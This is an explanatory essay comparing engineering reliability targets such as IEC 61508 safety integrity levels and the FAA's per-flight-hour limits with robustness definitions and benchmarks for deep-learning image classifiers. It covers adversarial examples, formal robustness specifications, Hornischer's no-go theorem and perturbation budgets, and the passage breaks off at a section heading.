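# Do robustness standards for deep learning need rethinking?

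## Reliability targets in engineering and the argument about deep networks

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the outputs match a collection of known answers. These networks recognise road signs, write text and operate other software. Researchers and standards bodies have set goals for how robust they should be. Definitions of robustness differ, but here it means how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change in specified ways.

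One criticism of robustness goals for deep networks compares them with the specifications used in reliability engineering, which grew out of military electronics in the 1940s and 1950s, when the vacuum tubes in radar sets failed often and at great cost. An engineer who specifies a radar part or a safety valve writes down what the part must do, where, for how long, and how often it may fail. Goals for deep networks often omit some of this. The dispute is over how much the omission matters and whether it can be fixed.

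### The five parts of a target

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated period. A usable reliability target has to specify what counts as a failure, the operating conditions, the period, and the tolerated probability of failure. The definition doesn't mention evidence, but a target also needs tests, field records or calculations that will show whether the system meets it.

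The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, gives a requirement for a pressure vessel in an overview of its main safety standard (IEC, 2022). A valve should open within two seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and this safety function should cut the risk by a factor of 150. An inspector can check this requirement because it specifies the failure (a valve still shut after two seconds), the condition (2.6 bar in that vessel) and the tolerated probability (one failure in 150 demands, or about 0.7%). The probability is set per demand rather than per period of time, which suits equipment that sits idle most of its life. Part of the evidence comes from proof tests, in which staff trip the valve on purpose to expose hidden faults.

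Equipment that runs continuously needs a failure rate instead. Suppose an electronic part fails at a constant rate λ of one failure per million hours. In any short interval dt, a part that still works fails with probability λ dt, so the surviving fraction R obeys dR/dt = −λR. With every part working at the start, the solution is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

Over a year of continuous use, or 8,760 hours, λt is 0.00876 and R is about 0.991, so a little under 1% of the parts fail. Over ten years R drops to about 0.916, so "99% reliable" is meaningful only with a stated period. The average life in this model is 1/λ, which is a million hours or 114 years. This is unrealistic for an electronic part because the constant failure rate describes only the middle of a part's life and ignores wear.

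The formula also gives the amount of testing needed. If the true rate were one failure per million hours, a test totalling three million part-hours would finish without a failure only 5% of the time, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. A failure-free test of that size, such as a thousand parts run for four months, is therefore decent evidence that the rate is lower, provided the test conditions resemble those in which the parts will be used.

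### Integrity levels and the billion-hour figure

IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, and Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, give the same numerical bands for them:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand (functions needed about once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions needed more often, or continuously) |
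|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because they use different units. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so the two bands describe about the same yearly risk for a function needed once a year.

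Secondary sources sometimes get the table wrong. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 10⁻⁶ as the lowest probability of failure on demand that can be claimed for a low-demand SIL 4 function. This contradicts both the table and the IEC, which caps risk reduction for SIL 4 at 100,000, equivalent to a probability of 10⁻⁵. The sources all agree on the hourly limit of 10⁻⁹. The IEC overview also mistakenly places a risk reduction of 80 in the SIL 2 band, although its own table puts it in SIL 1.

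*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aeroplanes, gives aviation's best-known reliability target. Each catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Catastrophic means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each condition separately, and an aeroplane may have many, so the target is not an overall limit of one crash per billion flight hours.

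In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aeroplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and divided the limit by a hundred, which gave 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition. The FAA still uses this figure, in terms harmonised with those of the European regulator. It warns that the figure is not an accident-rate goal.

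Both the IEC and the FAA require more than a numerical target. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The IEC requires more because it distinguishes random failures, which come from ageing and stress in hardware, from systematic failures, which Rausand describes as tied deterministically to a cause that only a change of design, manufacture or procedure can remove. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic, and a failure rate measured on hardware has little to do with them. A SIL therefore also sets requirements for how people work, including the choice of programming language. In a study of 34 control-system incidents that the IEC cites, the primary cause in 44% was a wrong or incomplete specification.

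### Image classifiers, and three kinds of rule

A deep network that classifies images takes a grid of pixel values, passes it through many layers of arithmetic and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. Developers first run an algorithm over training data, which consists of correctly labelled images. The algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors, and nobody writes down what makes something a stop sign. Developers then run the finished network on test data, labelled images kept out of training, and report the share it classifies correctly.

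A model with high accuracy can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately constructed to make it err. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, describe the typical case, in which noise too slight for a person to notice makes an image classifier return a wrong class with high confidence. Ordinary test images do not expose this weakness, so testers have to generate altered versions of each image.

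Disputes about such weaknesses involve standards, benchmarks and regulations. A standard is a published set of requirements or methods that an expert body has agreed on, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A benchmark is a fixed task with fixed data and a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare models, and it normally has no pass mark. A regulation is legally binding. In aviation, for example, the regulation requires that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable". The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from guidance that the FAA calls an acceptable means of showing compliance but not the only one, and that guidance refers to industry standards for methods of analysis.

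### A target for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a carmaker wants a target of the same kind for a network that reads road signs from a camera.

A sign classifier fails when the class it returns differs from the true one, but the true class can be a matter of opinion, as when snow covers half a sign or a picture of a stop sign appears on the back of a bus. Errors also differ in severity. Reading an 80 limit as 60 inconveniences the driver behind, while reading a stop sign as a speed limit may kill someone. Aviation classifies failures by severity, whereas a plain accuracy figure counts both errors equally. A carmaker willing to do the work can still define what counts as a failure and how severe each kind is.

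The operating conditions are harder to specify. Car engineers use the term operational design domain for the roads, traffic, speeds and weather in which a vehicle may drive itself, and *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends using the same concept to show where a system with learned parts can operate safely. A carmaker can list countries and weather types, but the network receives pixels, and the word "rain" does not determine which pixel patterns rain will produce on a faded sign with the sun low behind it. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of computer vision hazards with 1,469 entries, and they found no standard method of defining such an environment. If the target is to cover adversarial examples, it must also specify what an attacker may alter.

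Most goals for deep networks do not specify a time period. The period matters even though a network's parameters do not wear out, because authorities introduce new signs and camera lenses age. Test accuracy is also measured per image, whereas safety targets are set per hour or per demand. For example, a hypothetical car that passes 30 signs an hour with a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time would make 0.03 misreadings an hour. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, so the classifier would meet it only if fewer than one in 3,000 misreadings were dangerous. This calculation treats each sign as a single reading, but a camera photographs the same sign many times on approach, and the classifier may well misread it every time.

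A tolerated probability is easier to state than to derive. The valve's factor of 150 comes from a risk assessment of the whole plant, after engineers subtract the protection that other equipment gives. Deriving a figure for the sign reader requires knowing what the car does with a wrong answer and whether a digital map would catch it. Without that analysis, the figure used is usually the network's score on some test set, which doesn't establish what error rate is tolerable.

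Evidence is the easiest part to obtain, since testing a classifier on thousands of images takes minutes. It is less clear how well the results apply on the road. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that developers commonly split one collection of images into training data and test data. The two sets therefore resemble each other, but how closely they resemble the images the camera will capture in service is unknown or simply assumed.

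A target such as "95% correct on this test set" defines failure and provides some evidence about reliability. It doesn't specify a time period or a tolerated probability of failure, and the only operating conditions it covers are those that happened to be in the test set.

### Missing specifications

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, working at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, reached a similar diagnosis. Engineers who build safety-critical systems work from requirements to a design, then verify the design against the requirements. Using automated driving as their example, the researchers examined what a learned model could supply at each step. They found that it lacked a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability (a way for people to follow how the model reaches its output) and robustness.

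The two missing specifications have different causes. Requirements are missing because machine-learning researchers take the test data as given, so nobody states in advance which conditions the data should represent. This is a habit that can change. The design specification is missing because no engineer chooses the values inside a network. The paper calls this limitation essential and unavoidable, because the performance comes from fitting more parameters than anyone could set by hand. One consequence is that retraining a network to fix one fault can alter its behaviour everywhere.

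They propose using data in place of documents, with carefully specified test data as the requirements and deliberately designed training data as a large part of the design. In their worked example, a driving system's environment is 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and each condition has its own performance demand. By day the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, and by night 85% of each. The percentages are only illustrative, since no road authority would accept a 10% error rate on pedestrians. Unlike an ordinary test score, this format links stated conditions to a stated tolerance.

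The second half of *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* checks the four shortcomings against SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 series of standards on system and software quality. SQuaRE defines quality through countable elements, such as the number of failures in a period of observation. For each of 366 elements, the authors asked whether any of the four shortcomings would prevent an engineer from measuring it properly. They marked 20 of the 1,464 combinations as affected, eight because of missing requirements, seven because of lack of robustness and five because of the other two shortcomings.

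Twenty out of 1,464 is only 1.4%, which suggests that most of the old standard survives, but the 20 affect important measures of correctness and reliability. One SQuaRE measure of correctness is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number considered. B has no definite value because recognising a pedestrian may be one function or hundreds, depending on whether a child with an umbrella counts separately. A is uncertain because a slight change of input can flip the result. The failure count used to calculate mean time between failures is also affected, since rare cases may never appear during the observation. The check is limited evidence because it records three engineers' judgement about definitions, and they tested no network.

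Others have reached the same view of specifications. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) calls formal design specification of learned models "generally not feasible" and says they are commonly specified only in part, through the choice and coverage of training data. Lundteigen notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still the current one, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. One reason, according to Lundteigen, is that such a system's specification exists only implicitly, in its training data. The engineering guidance in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* gives more grounds for optimism. It also treats data as detailed requirements, but uses them alongside written requirements, with numerical performance objectives and tolerances where they apply.

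### The argument and the remedies on offer

Put together, these observations make an argument for changing the standards:

1. Nobody can tell whether a system meets a reliability target unless the target states the failure definition, the operating conditions, the period, the tolerated probability and the evidence.
2. Robustness goals for deep networks often leave one or more of these blank.
3. The blanks are not mere carelessness. Developers obtain a network's behaviour from examples, so the written specification from which an engineer would normally fill them does not exist.
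4. A standard or benchmark built on such a goal has the same blanks, and a pass or a high score therefore does not show how likely the network is to fail in use.
5. Developers, buyers and regulators nevertheless treat passes and scores as evidence that a network is fit for use.
6. Therefore the people who write robustness standards and benchmarks need to change them.

The mild version of the conclusion is that standards writers should fill in the missing parts. The stronger version is that some parts cannot be filled in for deep networks, so the standards should ask for a different kind of assurance. Which version follows depends mostly on premise 3 and on whether carefully chosen data can replace a written specification.

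The remedies on offer pull in different directions:

- Specify through data, so that the test set itself states the operating conditions and the performance due in each.
- Write requirements for one domain at a time, where engineers can list the conditions and the harmful errors.
- Use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network meets a specification for every input in a given set.
- Set probabilistic targets, which tolerate a stated share of failures among randomly drawn inputs or changes to them.
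- Toughen the benchmarks, by requiring attacks that testers design with knowledge of the particular defence they face.
- Accept that the network will err, and put rule-based safeguards and independent backups around it.
- Judge the development process as well as the product, as the IEC and the FAA already do for conventional software.

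## What robustness means and what counts as a failure

A robustness requirement depends on a definition of robustness, and the published definitions differ on what counts as a failure. In its 1990 glossary of software engineering, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave the traditional definition of robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. For AI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) traces this wording through several documents.

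A system can meet one of these wordings and fail the other. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier reads 60% of signs correctly both on clear days and in fog. It maintains its level of performance, as the ISO wording requires, but it gets 40% of signs wrong in fog, which is hard to call functioning correctly. The ISO wording is also impossible to meet as written, since no classifier keeps its accuracy when the camera lens is covered.

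ISO's documents are also inconsistent about how robustness relates to reliability. Wang and colleagues found that the quality model for AI systems, an extension of the SQuaRE series, lists robustness as a component of reliability, while in two other ISO documents, reliability is a component of robustness.

Researchers use "robustness" even more loosely. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) found that it could mean plain accuracy on held-out test images, accuracy on altered images, generalisation within or across domains, or resistance to adversarial attack. Only the adversarial work had clear formal definitions, even though natural image degradation such as bad weather often cut accuracy by as much as 30 to 40%. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, warns that different research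 communities still use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently.

### One network under three definitions

Even within the adversarial work, the result can depend on the definition of robustness. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compared several definitions that cover every altered image x within a distance ε of an original image x₀. Here f(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the classes for image x.

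- Classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score for every such x.
- Standard robustness: the scores move by no more than a fixed amount δ, so ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the scores move by no more than L times the change in the image, so ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L|x − x₀|.

The researchers trained small networks on two sets of images, one of clothing and one of traffic signs. They then used a verification program to establish, image by image, whether each definition held. These are the shares of test images that passed for the networks they had trained towards Lipschitz robustness:

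| Definition | Clothing network | Traffic-sign network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 100% | 97% |
| Classification robustness | 34% | 4.5% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0% | 0% |

The clothing network is therefore robust on every image, on a third of them or on none, depending on the definition.

An image can meet standard robustness but fail classification robustness in two ways. If the network misclassifies the original image, it stays wrong if its scores don't change. If the top two classes have nearly equal scores, a movement smaller than δ can swap them. Lipschitz robustness is stricter than standard robustness because the permitted movement in the scores shrinks in proportion to the alteration. When the alteration is a hundredth of the maximum size, the scores may move only a hundredth as far. A network that meets the Lipschitz condition with constant L also meets standard robustness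 with δ = Lε, but the reverse does not follow.

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) relaxes the Lipschitz condition by requiring it only with high probability for pairs of nearby inputs drawn at random. But random sampling can overstate robustness. When Casadio and colleagues sampled alterations instead of checking all of them, 100% met standard robustness and over 98% met a strengthened form of classification robustness. They considered these results deceptively high because random sampling misses the harder adversarial examples.

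### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Two philosophers, Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the different usages share a structure. To call a network robust, without saying more, is to leave the claim unfinished. A complete claim has four parts:

- The target is whatever should stay stable. Usually this is the network's performance in use, but it can also be a single prediction or an explanation of one.
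- The modifier is whatever changes, such as the lighting, the mix of patients or the make of X-ray machine.
- The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers.
- The tolerance is how far the target may move.

The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance,

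d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the difference between the target's ordinary value and its value after the change. The notation do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m, rather than observing cases where it has that value.

The running example is a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A hospital group might choose accuracy as the target, the X-ray machine as the modifier, its four types of machine as the domain and three percentage points as the tolerance. If accuracy is 90% on the usual machine and 85% on one of the others, the network is not robust. The causal notation matters because the hospital with the oldest machine may also have the oldest patients. A comparison between hospitals would mix the two effects, whereas do(M) = m changes only the machine. A rise from 90% to 95% also violates the formula as written, so the group would need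 a d that measures only losses in accuracy.

Freiesleben and Grote leave the domain and the tolerance to the user. Some data will always make a model's performance drop, so they think a universal domain, such as ISO's "any circumstances", makes little sense. The tolerance depends on what is at stake. A network that supports clinical decisions should have a much smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan likewise tie the acceptable loss of accuracy to how serious errors are in the field concerned.

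Compared with a reliability target, this analysis covers the definition of failure and the operating conditions well, but it treats time only as a source of change. For example, a dry cough was a better sign of COVID-19 in 2020 than by the end of 2022. The analysis also sets no tolerated probability of failure, which is a larger gap. Every change in the domain counts equally, so a single failure makes a network "not robust", however rare the case. For Freiesleben and Grote, this is part of what distinguishes robustness from uncertainty quantification, which weights cases by their likelihood. An engineer who needs a failure rate has to supply those likelihoods separately.

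The tolerance is also relative to the network's ordinary performance, so a network that always guesses at random counts as perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote answer that the analysis is worth doing only for networks that already perform well on ordinary data. That is sensible, but a requirement must then set a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on how far performance may fall.

### Robustness "of what" and "to what"

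The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but sets no metrics or thresholds. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue for adding domain-specific standards to the general ones. To make a requirement like the Act's testable, they build on Freiesleben and Grote and ask what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what").

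Robustness is defined relative to a measure of performance, and the right measure depends on which errors do harm. A video filter for children needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A shop trying to detect theft may prefer high recall, meaning that the system catches most thefts, and accept some false alarms. The children's filter has failed if it loses precision on new videos, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

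What a model needs to be robust to depends on how it is used, the data and the type of model. Tamponi and colleagues illustrate this with two published studies of disease detection. Both used convolutional networks, a common design for images, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a condition than to one without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

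In the first study, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues trained a network on microscope slides from 897 kidney-cancer patients in the public Cancer Genome Atlas and tested it on 249 patients from Aachen, Germany. The network sorted known cancers into three subtypes, though Tamponi and colleagues describe the task as detecting cancer. It scored 0.960. The researchers then attacked the images with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. At three increasing attack strengths, the score fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429, which is worse than guessing. In a blinded test, human observers could detect the noise only when it was over a hundred times stronger than in the strongest of these attacks.

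*Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* describes a network trained to find signs of tuberculosis in images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. The network scored 0.85 on other images from that hospital and 0.70 on images from the US National Institutes of Health. The score dropped even though nobody had attacked the network. The paper also cites a finding by Harris and colleagues that 80% of published work on detecting tuberculosis from chest X-rays either trained and tested on the same databases or did not comment on the test databases.

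The kidney network's score of 0.960 came from a hospital outside its training data. It therefore performed well in a new hospital but very poorly under attack, so calling it "robust" makes sense only if we specify what it is robust to.

Whether a remedy works also depends on the attack. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained the network on attacked images, its score under the strongest of the three attacks rose from 0.429 to 0.932, but they warn that such training requires precise knowledge of the future attack. They also recommended vision transformers, a newer design, as inherently robust. Without special training, the transformers' score fell only to 0.827. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes later attacks that exploit how transformers relate distant parts of an image, so calling transformers inherently robust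 was too strong.

Tamponi and colleagues present each test as following from the network's circumstances, since tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology and a chest X-ray network can be expected to encounter new populations. This is only partly convincing. The two teams were studying different questions, and a pathology network will also encounter unfamiliar scanners, just as an X-ray network may encounter tampering. In the X-ray test, the population and the meaning of the labels both changed. One dataset contained confirmed tuberculosis, while the other contained features associated with it, so some of the fall from 0.85 to 0.70 may come from the labels rather than the population.

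### Robustness as a formal specification

For adversarial examples, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the definition into a specification of the kind used in formal verification. A verification problem has a system, an environment in which it operates and a specification of correct behaviour. They treated the network f as the system, the attacker as the environment and robustness as the specification. For a given input x, the network fails if there is an altered input x* that meets three constraints:

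1. Admissibility: x* belongs to a set of allowed inputs.
2. Distance: x* is close enough to x, typically μ(x, x*) ≤ α, where μ is some measure of difference.
3. Target behaviour: the change from x to x* alters the network's behaviour in the way the attacker wants, by at least β.

For a stop sign, the allowed inputs might be photographs of the sign with stickers on it. The distance μ could be the share of the sign that the stickers cover, with α set at 5%. The target behaviour could be any answer other than "stop", or specifically "speed limit", which is harder to achieve. An attacker can either look for the smallest α that produces the wrong answer, or fix α and look for the worst error.

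Dreossi and colleagues showed that a wide range of published attacks fit this scheme. It is general because the user chooses the allowed inputs, the measure of distance, the limit α, the target behaviour and the threshold β. People disagree about these choices, and the formalisation doesn't resolve their disagreements. It does make omissions hard to miss, because nobody can evaluate the specification until someone has filled in every symbol. It covers one input at a time and doesn't include a failure rate or a period of use.

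The choice of target behaviour also determines whether correctness matters. Under one common definition, the network fails when altering the image changes its answer, so that f(x*) ≠ f(x). The change counts as a failure even if it corrects a mistake. A network that reads every stop sign as a speed limit sign, whether or not the image has been altered, has no failures on stop signs by this definition.

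Comparing the network's answer with the true label avoids this. Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare it with the network's own original output, though, because using the label mixes accuracy with robustness and penalises a network whose output is stable but wrong. Separating the two makes sense when diagnosing a fault in training, but a safety requirement has to refer to the true label somewhere, since a car that consistently drives through stop signs is not safe.

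### The missing oracle

Software testers call the source of correct answers an oracle. For a program that sorts numbers, the oracle is a rule that each number must be at least as large as the one before and no number may be missing. There is no such rule for determining what most images show. If someone could write a procedure that determined whether a photograph contained a stop sign, nobody would need to train a network to do it. Instead, people label the images, and testers use those labels in place of an oracle.

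Wrong labels limit what a test can establish. If one label in 200 is wrong, a network that makes no mistakes would score 99.5%, so the test could not confirm an error rate of one in a thousand, let alone the lower rates that safety functions require.

Testers usually assume that altering an image leaves its true class unchanged, so they give the altered image the original's label without asking anyone to look at it. This assumption is reasonable for a car rotated by five degrees, an example that Wang and colleagues use, but less certain for medical images. The observers in the kidney study judged whether noise was visible, not whether a pathologist would still reach the same diagnosis.

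Metamorphic testing reduces the need for labels by checking whether a network's answer responds properly to a known transformation of the input. If a network classifies an image as a car and the rotated image as a lorry, testers can tell without a label that at least one answer is wrong. The method misses the error if the network classifies both images of a car as a lorry.

The assumption about labels fails near the border between two classes. Casadio and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain "uncertain" images, for which a small alteration should ideally change the class. For example, the top stroke of a handwritten 1 might grow a little longer in each of a series of pictures until the digit is a clear 7. The correct label changes somewhere in the series, and people would disagree about where. A network that gives every picture the same label as the next one must be wrong at one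 end of the series. Training for classification robustness on many images of this kind can therefore reduce accuracy.

### Hornischer's no-go result

The same series of digits illustrates a simple case of a theorem in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025). Suppose that any realistic image of a digit can turn into any other through a chain of realistic images, each within a distance ε of the last. Suppose also that the network's classification of images as 1s is trustworthy only if it is robust everywhere, meaning that whenever the network classifies an image as a 1, it also classifies every realistic image within ε as a 1. If a network meets this condition and classifies a clear 1 correctly, it must also classify the next image in the chain as a 1, and so on all the way to the 7. Such a network therefore classifies either every realistic image of a digit as a 1 or none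 of them.

The general theorem does without the chain of images and fixes no definition of robustness or trustworthiness. Let φ be a behaviour, such as "reads the image as a 7", and write □φ for "shows φ robustly". The theorem has four premises:

1. Factivity: if the network robustly shows φ on an input, it shows φ on that input (□φ → φ). This is hard to deny if robustness covers all similar inputs, because every input is similar to itself.
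2. Robustness: if φ is trustworthy, the network shows it robustly whenever it shows it at all (φ → □φ). Hornischer compares this with knowledge. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, since a glance a minute earlier would have given the wrong answer.
3. Countermodels: if φ is trustworthy and the network does not show it on some input, then there is an input on which it robustly does not show φ. A completely black image, for instance, should robustly not be a 7.
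4. Moore-closure: if φ is trustworthy, so is the behaviour ψ = φ ∨ □¬φ. In words, the network either shows φ already or would not show it after any slight change to the input.

These premises, together with some basic rules of logic, make every trustworthy behaviour trivial. If the network shows φ on one input similar to s, it shows φ on all inputs similar to s, so there is no boundary between images it classifies as a 7 and images it doesn't.

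To see why, suppose that a border exists. Then there is an image that the network does not classify as a 7, although it classifies a similar image as one, so ψ is false on the first image. ψ is trustworthy by Moore-closure, and Countermodels then implies that ψ is robustly false on some image. The network robustly does not classify that image as a 7. But by Factivity ψ is false on the same image, which is possible only if a slight change would produce a 7. This is a contradiction, so there is no border. The Robustness premise completes the proof, because any 7 must then be a robust 7. The argument adapts the logician Frederic Fitch's proof, published in 1963, that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

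How much this rules out depends on what "robustly" means. If it means "for every image within a fixed distance ε", and trustworthy behaviour means behaviour that is robust everywhere, then all four premises hold. The network can then separate only groups of images that are at least ε apart. This is harmless where the classes are that far apart, but it rules out a useful classifier where a 1 can change gradually into a 7.

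A weaker notion lets each image have its own safe distance, however small. This allows non-trivial behaviour, so the argument in Countermodels fails, but almost any network meets the standard. Typical networks are continuous functions, so if a network labels an image a stop sign whenever its score exceeds 0.9, every image with that label has some neighbourhood in which the score stays above 0.9. This is true however badly the network was trained, and the neighbourhood may be too small for a computer to represent.

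Hornischer considers a probabilistic notion more promising. It counts a behaviour as robust if the network shows it with a probability above some threshold when nearby inputs are drawn at random. The conflict remains, because under mild conditions this notion still satisfies a weak form of Factivity that is enough for the proof. Hornischer's example of non-trivial behaviour gives up Countermodels and has only two possible inputs, so it shows that the conflict can be avoided but is weak evidence about real classifiers.

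Countermodels is plausible for "reads the image as a 7", where the black image is an obvious counterexample, but the proof applies it to ψ, where it is easier to doubt. A counterexample to ψ would be an image that lies on the border and stays on it after every slight change, which Factivity makes impossible. Applying Countermodels to ψ therefore amounts to assuming that there is no border. It is hard to see why a trustworthy classifier should have no border, so either Countermodels or Moore-closure should be rejected.

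The theorem also concerns behaviour that is robust on every input. It does not rule out requiring a network to keep its answer unchanged within a distance ε of 95% of test images, because the remaining 5% can include the images near a border. Wang and colleagues describe another solution, from work by Leino and colleagues, in which the classifier may decline to answer. The network then counts as globally robust if no two images within a distance δ receive conflicting answers, where a refusal does not conflict with any answer. A strip of refusals at least δ wide separates the 1s from the 7s. For a traffic-sign reader, the requirement would also have to specify how often the network may refuse and what the car does after a refusal.

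## Which input changes a network must withstand

Most robustness requirements for image classifiers limit changes by a distance ε, as did the definitions that Casadio and colleagues compared. For a network F and an image x, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, write the requirement that the label must not change as

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

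The perturbation set contains every image x′ within the limit, and the network must still behave correctly on all of them. Researchers call this set a ball because it contains every point within a fixed distance ε of the original image, and they call ε the attacker's budget.

Benchmarks usually use the true label instead of F(x). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a network labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing that share exactly is rarely feasible, so testers attack each image and count how many the network still labels correctly, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy.

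### Two distances, two requirements

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes to each number, the two most common distances are:

- Maximum change (written ℓ∞): the largest change to any single number, max |dᵢ|.
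- Euclidean distance (written ℓ₂): the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(d₁² + d₂² + …).

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. RobustBench tests it with a maximum change of 8/255 and, separately, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 3,072 numbers. An attacker with the first budget may move all of them by 8 steps out of 255, which adds up to a Euclidean change of

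√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

This is more than three times the Euclidean budget. But an attacker with the Euclidean budget may use all of it on one number and change it by 127 steps, about sixteen times what the maximum-change budget allows. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so a network can meet one requirement and fail the other.

The same budget also allows a larger total change in a larger image. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, RobustBench halves the maximum change to 4/255. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so the total Euclidean change can still reach about 6.1.

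### Why distance became the norm

Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then proposed measuring a network's error rate within a fixed distance of each test image. The three intended this as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues. By 2018 the best solutions were essentially those that trained directly on the distance measure, and they didn't seem to carry over.

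Testers like a distance limit because it lets them reuse the original image's label for millions of altered versions. The limit, ε, must be small enough that the true class never changes. Croce and colleagues took their values of ε from earlier work, where they had been chosen to meet this requirement.

Distance is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values, so the distance is large, but few people will notice. Large changes in meaning can also be the same size as invisible ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a Euclidean change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

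Attacks with the same limit on how much they can change an image can still differ in how visible they are. For *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with a maximum change of 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another. The attacks had altered all 40 images, so these figures rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would detect them.

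Researchers still use the 8/255 budget for newer models that take both images and text, but they no longer always describe it as invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that such changes were about equal, on an automated measure of perceptual difference, to cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. A minority were visible on close inspection.

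### What real attackers can do

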